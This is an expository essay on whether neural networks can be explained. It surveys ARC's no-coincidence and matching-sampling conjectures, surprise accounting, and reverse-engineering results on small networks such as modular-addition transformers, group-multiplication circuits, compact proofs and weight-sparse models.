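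The measurements Lillicrap and Kording cite are less discouraging than the argument. In 2019, engineers could not readily shrink networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, below about 100,000 parameters. At 16 bits each, that is 200,000 bytes, or about as much text as a short novel. A better method might shrink them further. Lillicrap and Kording point out that people still can't understand the shrunken networks. Since people can read a novel of that length, something other than length must make these networks hard to understand.

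A long description need not be opaque. A phone book with a million entries has no rule that connects names to numbers, but anyone can look up a number and explain why the book gives it. If a network stored its facts this way, a full description of the network would be enormous, but one line could explain why it predicts that a balloon will pop. Incompressible knowledge makes a single answer opaque only if the network mixes its facts so thoroughly that every answer depends on most of them. That may happen, but it doesn't follow from the complexity of the world.

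### The recipe for the weights

The training code, the data and the random seed together determine a network's weights, as long as the hardware does its arithmetic in a fixed order. So the description length of the weights is never much more than the combined length of those three. This limit doesn't help for an image classifier such as AlexNet, from 2012. Its weights, about 60 million of them, take up 240 megabytes at 32 bits each, and the 1.2 million photographs it learned from take up far more.

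AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no training data from the world. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to specify everything about AlphaZero. (ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how networks behave.) In terms of description length, Go is therefore highly compressible, although Lillicrap and Kording treat it as a game that resists compression. But nobody has a short description that a player could use to choose a good move in a reasonable time.

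AlphaZero's training recipe is a short description of its weights, but someone could use it to rebuild the network and still have no idea why it sacrificed a bishop. A short description therefore need not explain the behaviour. A table filled in by coin tosses usually has no exact description much shorter than the table itself, yet there is nothing of interest left to explain once we know that each entry was set by a coin toss.

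ARC's post discusses a measure called *sophistication*, which separates structure from noise. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object is a typical member. A coin-toss table has sophistication close to zero because it is a typical member of the set of all tables, which takes one line to specify. The post also considers limits on running time, since a program that reproduces AlphaZero quickly may have to be much longer than one that repeats the entire training run. It suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, but describes these ideas as half-baked.

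### No proof that a large network is incompressible

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers might look for a proof that nobody can understand a network trained on a complex task. If this means a proof that the network has no short description, then no such proof exists, as Gregory Chaitin showed in the early 1970s.

Chaitin's argument uses a program that searches for proofs that an object has no short description. The program takes any axioms that a computer can list and that prove only true statements, and goes through every possible proof in order. When it finds a proof that some particular object's shortest description is more than a million bits long, it prints that object and stops. Suppose the program itself is 10,000 bits long. If it ever stopped, it would be a 10,000-bit description of an object that has no description under a million bits. That is impossible, so the program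 never stops and no such proof exists. The same reasoning works for any limit greater than the program's length. Adding axioms raises the limit only by roughly the length of the new axioms.

By the counting argument, all but a tiny fraction of coin-toss tables with 1,048,576 entries need more than a million bits to describe. We can therefore be practically certain that a newly tossed table does, even though no one could prove it for any particular table. This argument doesn't apply to a large trained network, because the network wasn't produced by coin tosses alone. Even if researchers search for years and find no short description, they can't prove that none exists.

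Chaitin's theorem doesn't make a short description more likely to exist. It also applies only when there is no limit on how long a description may take to run. A computer could run every program of at most 100 bits for a billion steps and check whether any of them prints a network's weights, although there are about $2.5\times10^{30}$ such programs.

### Coincidences and reasons

People usually want to know why a network has a particular property, rather than why it does everything it does, and a function with no short description can have properties that are easy to explain. Suppose a machine writes "yes" in the first thousand entries of a table and fills in the rest by tossing coins. The rest have no pattern, but anyone who reads the machine's instructions can explain the first thousand.

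The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a *no-coincidence principle*, which is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* illustrates it with the digits of π. Mathematicians believe that each digit turns up 10% of the time, though nobody has proved it. If 3 turned up 11% of the time, they would expect somebody to be able to explain why.

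The reason doesn't have to be a proof. Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes is unproved, but there is good reason to expect it to hold for large numbers. Near $4\times10^{18}$, about one number in 43 is prime. If primes are scattered roughly at random, an even number of that size is the sum of two primes in about $10^{15}$ different ways, so it would be an outrageous coincidence for any such number to have none.

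### ARC's computational conjecture

ARC turned Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture about circuits of logic gates. A circuit is reversible if each gate's output determines its input, so different inputs give different outputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output also ending in $n$ zeros.

For a random circuit, this would be extraordinary. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the bit strings, each of these inputs has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The probability that none of them does is roughly

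$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n=10$, there are 1,048,576 such inputs, and we expect about 1,024 of them to give an output ending in ten zeros. The probability that none does is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$.

Some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit turns $n$ zeros at the end into $n$ ones, and anyone who notices the flipping knows why $P$ holds. The conjecture is that every circuit with property $P$ has some such structure, and that a short hint can point it out. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, the verifier, that receives a circuit $C$ and a string of bits π, the advice, such that:

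- for every circuit with property $P$, there is some π that makes $V$ accept, with a length at most polynomial in the size of the circuit;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes $V$ accept.

ARC first considered a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could check for that by trying a few inputs, without any explanation. Trying inputs doesn't work for $P$. With $n=100$, a typical circuit lacks the property, but finding an input that shows this would take around $10^{30}$ tries.

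Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that property $P$ has to be so unlikely that we wouldn't expect any circuit to have it by chance. ARC suggests random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, where each gate is one of 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. When $n$ is 10, $P$ isn't unlikely enough, because there are more than $10^{4600}$ possible circuits and we would expect a great many to have $P$ by chance. When $n$ is 20, there are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ circuits, but each has $P$ with a probability of only about $10^{-455{,}000}$, so luck is not a believable explanation if one of them has it.

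### Why the verifier may make mistakes

The 99% matters because a verifier that never made a mistake would settle a famous problem. To see why, take any circuit $F$ that reads $n$ bits and answers 1 or 0. We can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of $n$ bits each, $x$, $y$ and $z$. It leaves all three blocks alone if $F(x)=1$, and flips every bit of $z$ if $F(x)=0$. (Running it twice restores the input, so it is reversible.)

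When $z$ is all zeros, the output also ends in $n$ zeros exactly when $F(x)=1$. So the new circuit has property $P$ exactly when $F$ is unsatisfiable, meaning that it never outputs 1. (A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly says "satisfiable" here.) Deciding whether a circuit has property $P$ is therefore coNP-hard. If $V$ rejected every circuit that lacks the property, the advice would be a short, quickly checkable proof that $F$ is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable $F$ would have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP, which most researchers think is false.

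ARC's verifier $V$ only has to evaluate evidence, so it can accept some circuits that lack property $P$. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other $2n$. There are then only $2^n$ cases, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of ending in zeros, so the circuit has $P$ with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. When such a circuit has $P$ by luck, the only structure the advice can describe is that the first $n$ bits stay the same. $V$ must accept on that basis, so it will also wrongly accept the other 63%. The conjecture allows this because very few random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

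Nobody is likely to settle the conjecture soon. If NP equals coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. If the conjecture is true, ARC expects that it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they probably can't rule out that some circuit has property $P$ by chance.

The blog post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives a reason to doubt the conjecture. It shows that, under one further assumption, a verifier that makes mistakes on 1% of circuits can be turned into one that makes mistakes on as small a fraction as we like. The assumption is roughly that translating one hard problem into another doesn't turn nearly all circuits into ones the verifier gets wrong. This result brings the conjecture closer to NP = coNP, and the author is inclined to think the conjecture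 false. But the advice and the running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, so the amplified conjecture is still much weaker than NP = coNP. An ARC researcher replied that even the amplified version seems plausible.

### Neural networks that behave like random functions

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, so it needs a version for neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random networks that behave like random functions, meaning that their outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Using an approximation for wide networks, they showed that deep networks behave this way if and only if the function each unit applies to its summed input is nonlinear and has an average output of zero when that input is normally distributed.

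ReLU's average output is about 0.4, so it fails the test. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, three layers of ReLU raise it to about 0.74, and with enough layers the network gives nearly the same output for almost all inputs. If we subtract $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ (about 0.4) from each unit's output, the correlation instead falls to about 0.29 after three layers and approaches zero as more are added. Dunbar and Aaronson propose using these modified networks in the conjecture and replacing $P$ with a new coincidence, that no input from some large set makes all the outputs negative.

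This result brings the conjecture closer to AI, but it covers only untrained networks, whose width generally must grow exponentially with their depth. Dunbar and Aaronson add that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect them inside AI models, which seems too strong. If the conjecture is false, every verifier either accepts no short explanation for some circuits with property $P$ or accepts too many random circuits. We can't infer from either failure how often training would produce an inscrutable circuit.

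### Counting surprise in bits

We also need a way to tell a good explanation from a poor one. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores an explanation by adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once we have it. Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin toss.

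The post considers a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that reads eight bits and always outputs "true". Two halves of the circuit read the same eight bits, and a final gate combines their outputs. There are 256 possible inputs, so without an explanation the outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, since it could have been an AND. But an OR of two random bits is true three quarters of the time, so each "true" now carries only $\log_2(1/0.75)\approx0.415$ bits of surprise.

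| What we have noticed so far | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, these patterns make the two halves of the circuit give opposite outputs. One of the two is always true, so an OR of them is always true.

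Surprise accounting also covers Lillicrap and Kording's balloons example. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a list of those facts is a good enough explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise. ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of selection that went into the network, because there is then no reason to expect a better one.

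In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interfere with one another. For instance, Jason Gross and colleagues' compact proofs of a small network's accuracy guarantee less as they get shorter. In its explanations, ARC instead assumes the parts don't interfere unless someone has pointed out that they do.

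### Competing with sampling

During 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began to judge explanations mainly by how well they predict a network's average output. The usual way to estimate this average is to run the network on a sample of random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that an estimate based on the network's structure can always be at least as good as one from sampling, for the same amount of computing.

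Write θ for the network's weights, and split its input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The principle is that every type of network has an estimator $G$, and every choice of weights has an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

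Here $M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output. The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ random values of $x$, and $G$ may take about as long as running the network that many times. The context $c$ is included so that π can't simply contain the average, since π is too short to hold a separate average for every context.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, which ARC defines only loosely. Its estimates can't rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits, a crude analysis predicts an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that we try. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because the results correct the prediction only for those hundred inputs. A higher estimate would require a structural reason.

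A mechanistic estimate can be far better than one based on outputs alone when the system has structure to use. Suppose an alarm goes off only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows that the alarm depends on these three independent conditions can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$. An observer who only watches the alarm would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see it go off once.

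"Short" here means short compared with a table of every input and output. An explanation can be as long as the network's weights and still satisfy the principle, and the advice in the no-coincidence conjecture can be longer than the circuit. So even if ARC's conjectures are true, a network may have no explanation much shorter than its own computation, which is what opacity of incompressibility means. The conjectures are also compatible with Wolfram's claim that learned computations are irreducible, since ARC accepts that an estimator may have to work through the parts of a network that are effectively random.

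### Results on random and trained networks

The best result so far is for wide networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it on a single input. (MLPs are multi-layer perceptrons.)

Wu and colleagues' method tracks the distribution of activations in each layer. If a unit's total is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average after ReLU is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. A unit in the next layer adds up many such values, so its total is also close to normal. They describe the distributions with *cumulants*. The first two kinds are the means and the covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution.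 The method computes the cumulants one layer at a time, and including higher ones makes it slower but, in wide networks, more accurate.

For a network with $n$ units per layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs about $n$ times less computing than sampling to reach the same error, if that error is small enough. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

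The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With a budget equivalent to about 5,700 samples, its estimates for events that occur about once in 570,000 cases were accurate to within 30%. Sampling with the same budget would almost always produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

Random networks haven't learned anything, though. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer apply once training begins. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction, with the result for random networks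 as part of the "base case". He expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

Even very small trained networks can be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, several of which learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 parameters, ARC used the weights to predict the error rate, about one in 13,000, with an explanation of about 40 bits. ARC also thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. But for one with 432, its researchers worked out what only 5 of the 16 hidden units do, and they couldn't predict its 95.3% accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still called it surprisingly difficult to match sampling on such networks.

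### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to run it in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that its plan rests mainly on two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is "very likely to be true". The other is that explaining an interesting phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, and he puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically, handling real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't.

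Christiano argues from the history of science that surprising behaviour has an explanation. Simulated billiard balls may turn out to favour one side of the table, or a search method may work 99% of the time when everyone expected 1%. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood why. This is evidence, but it is probably biased, because people investigate surprises they have managed to notice and describe, and they tend to publish when they succeed. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not anyone would have noticed it. Christiano replies in effect that networks differ from the systems mathematicians study only in being more complex, but that is the point in dispute.

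The bet on finding explanations is riskier, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has recognised for some time. Its earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, concedes that there is no simple intuitive story for why this should be feasible. Christiano hopes that if gradient descent can find a behaviour, it can also find the explanation. He is somewhat optimistic about doing both by machine because people have found and explained thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand.

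One reader commented that this sounds like a bet on P = NP. Christiano answered that the two aren't really related. One reason is that ARC doesn't plan to start from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a network in this way, studying its weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to build up the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it appears. This is like watching someone multiply two primes instead of having to factor their 600-digit product. If ARC is right, a company could have an explanation of the model it trained, while someone who downloads the weights might never find one.

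In one version of the matching sampling principle, finding the explanation takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. Even if ARC's approach works, this could double the cost of a model. Nobody has yet shown how to turn the structure a network learns into such an explanation, except in very simple cases. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

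### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. In *Competing with sampling*, these explanations are written in a formal language and could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would read them and produce an estimate. So even if ARC's programme succeeded completely, a network could remain opaque to people trying to understand why it behaves as it does.

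When a reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like, Christiano replied that it should predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games. If the program sometimes chose not to play well, the predicted chance of winning would be lower in those games. But the explanation would never include the statement that the program wasn't trying, and it wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess.

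## Small networks that have been reverse-engineered

Starting in 2023, researchers trained small networks on simple tasks and tried to work out from the weights which algorithms the networks had learned. In several cases they succeeded, and the algorithm took only a few lines to write down.

### Addition on a clock face

If a meeting starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding and keeping the remainder after division by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer the others. This kind of delayed generalisation is called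 grokking.

The network places each number on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and the network represents it by the angle's cosine and sine. These waves are called Fourier components. Any pattern over the 113 numbers is a sum of such waves, and most patterns need many of them, but this network relied on only five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its middle layers combine the waves for $a$ and $b$ using two identities from school trigonometry:

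$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb,$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\,\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\,\sin w_kb.$$

Call these two results $X_k$ and $Y_k$. The last layer then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$X_k\cos w_kc+Y_k\sin w_kc.$$

For each $c$, $\cos w_kc$ and $\sin w_kc$ are fixed numbers, so they can be weights. By a similar identity, the score equals the cosine of $w_k(a+b-c)$, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

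With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, the right answer gets 1 and an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. If we add up all five frequencies with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the one that is off by 8 gets only about 1.4.

A sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by ablation, removing or overwriting part of the network to see what changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Erasing the ten directions in the activations that carry the five cosines and five sines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all answers as equally likely. Replacing 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas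 in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3%.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training. They measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and found that it built the circular algorithm gradually, between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, while it was still failing on new examples. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The researchers still had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

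### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two similar transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) and used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other had attention that always gave both numbers the same weight, and it used a previously undescribed algorithm, the Pizza.

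The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 12 and 1, 11 and 2, 5 and 8, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 12:30 to 6:30. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by identifying which line the midpoint is on. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute because $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

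The Pizza has a weakness that made it possible to tell the two apart. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock face, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums differ. In general, the Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|,$$

which is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues cut each network down to a single circle. As predicted, the second network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between $a$ and $b$, while the first network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The second network compensated for the weakness by using several circles: with one it got 33% of answers right, and with three it got 91%.

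Some networks used neither algorithm, and others ran several imperfect Pizzas at once. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that all these networks follow one more abstract plan. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which we can identify a number from 0 to 90 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the frequencies well. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in trained networks. Their account is compatible with Zhong's, because networks can follow the same abstract plan but carry it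 out differently, just as programmers can implement one search method with different data structures. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail we include.

Some differences between networks are even more superficial. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, each trained from different random starting weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy was useless on another copy's activations. Once McCann rotated those activations, it worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on.

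### Two accounts of the same shuffles

Modular addition is a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. Another group is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five cards, where combining means doing one shuffle and then another. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks handle every group in roughly the way the Clock handles addition, but with the idea of rotation extended to matrices. For the cards, the network would convert each shuffle into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and find the shuffle whose matrix matches the product.

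Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same experiment for shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. They found units that answer simple questions about the combined shuffle, such as whether the first card ends up in fifth place. One such unit gives the first shuffle a number that depends only on where it sends the first card: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places one to five. It gives the second shuffle a number that depends only on which place it moves to fifth: −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. If the first shuffle sends the card to place two and the second moves place two to fifth, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second moves place four to fifth instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, so the first card is certainly not in fifth place. ReLU discards negative totals, so another unit with the signs reversed has to cover those. There are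 25 questions of this kind, one for each card and place, and the answers together identify the shuffle. (The sets of shuffles that share an answer are called cosets.)

Stander and colleagues tested their circuit with causal experiments, but they acknowledged that two teams had reverse-engineered the same kind of network and disagreed about what it did. They concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even when the network is trained on some of the best-understood objects in mathematics.

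Later work partly reconciled the two accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, identified structure that both had missed. They turned their own account into a proof that guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. McCracken and colleagues think their abstract plan may also cover shuffles, since it treats cosets as a special case. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) aims to compute in advance where training on such tasks will end, using little more than the table of combinations. If this works, it is a counterexample, for small networks, to the claim in *The Opacity of Descent* that researchers can't foresee what kind of solution training will find.

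### Turning an explanation into a proof

The dispute over shuffles shows why researchers want a way to score explanations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score an explanation by how much it helps prove that a network is accurate.

One set of 151 small networks was trained, from different random starts, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each is an attention-only transformer with one layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. All 151 work in much the same way. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so a number five higher than another gets about 480 times as much.

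Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is a record of that calculation for one network's weights. The record is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof uses no explanation of how the network works. It runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million, and counts the correct answers. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of its inputs. For example, the network must be correct on the input 10, 20, 50, 30 if it is correct on every input that contains 50, ends in 30, and fills any other places with copies of 50, 30 and at most one of 10 and 20. The calculation therefore only has to consider combinations of three numbers, of which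 there are far fewer.

Even shorter proofs rely on the idea that the network attends more to larger numbers. If every other number is well below the largest, the calculation can treat them all alike and assume they have the worst possible effect on the answer. It may have to count the remaining inputs as wrong. For example, if it does this for every input with another number one to four below the largest, it counts about 23% of all inputs as wrong, even if the network gets most of them right.

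| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and how attention mixes inputs | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Subcubic | Also that attention grows with size | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Quadratic, for the attention part | Also a one-pattern approximation of attention | 31.6% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |

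The guarantees in the table are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded to powers of two. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. They also tested 604 networks with other input lengths or ranges of numbers. For networks that take 20 numbers as input, brute force would need about $2^{148}$ operations, too many to carry out, but the cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed 88% accuracy.

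Proof length measures compression because a proof has to cover every input. Without an explanation, we have to treat the network as a table with 64 scores for each of $64^4$ inputs, which is $2^{30}$ numbers. A proof can be shorter only if some regularity in the network lets it cover many inputs at once. The strength of the guarantee then measures whether the regularity is real. The proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a vague or false explanation gives a weak guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

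The short proofs compress the table more than the network. By my count, the network has 8,320 weights, and the subcubic proof leaves about as many numbers unexplained. The description "attend to large numbers and copy them" is far shorter than either set of numbers, but nobody has found a way to derive a 99% guarantee from it without looking up thousands of numbers. Gross and colleagues could not find a shortcut for the copying part, which they also did not fully understand.

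In general, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. But among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was stronger for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. For instance, the main pattern in the attention part was on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The closer a network came to having only that pattern, the more accuracy the proof could guarantee.

The main obstacle was small, unstructured errors. Suppose a calculation has 10,000 independent errors, each of +0.01 or −0.01. They will usually cancel to a total of around 1, but a proof that doesn't establish their signs must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. Surprise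 accounting, ARC's way of scoring explanations, avoids this problem by not requiring a proof.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can try to train networks that are easier to explain, instead of explaining whatever ordinary training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a network's weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit was connected to only a few others.

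The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task well with every other unit fixed at its average activation. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, showing that the model depended on it.

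One task is to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit responds to either kind of mark, and another is positive for double and negative for single. Attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

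Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and outputs two if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes on long nested lists, because the signal is averaged over more tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Long nested lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability, whose workings nobody had explained. A correct prediction about inputs outside the original tests is better evidence for an explanation than a good fit on the tests themselves.

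*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more of the weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, less than a thousandth of the number Kimi K3 uses for each token. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also chose the three circuits they studied by hand because these looked simple, and each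 still took a researcher about a day.

In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This suggests that sparse models could help explain ordinary ones, although so far only for very simple behaviour.

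### Too many explanations

A network can also have many explanations that fit it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, and found an average of 536 that matched the activations.

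Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. One way to compute "exclusive or" is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. To test whether a unit carries one of these intermediate results, we can copy its activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and see whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 ways to match the network with these algorithms that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

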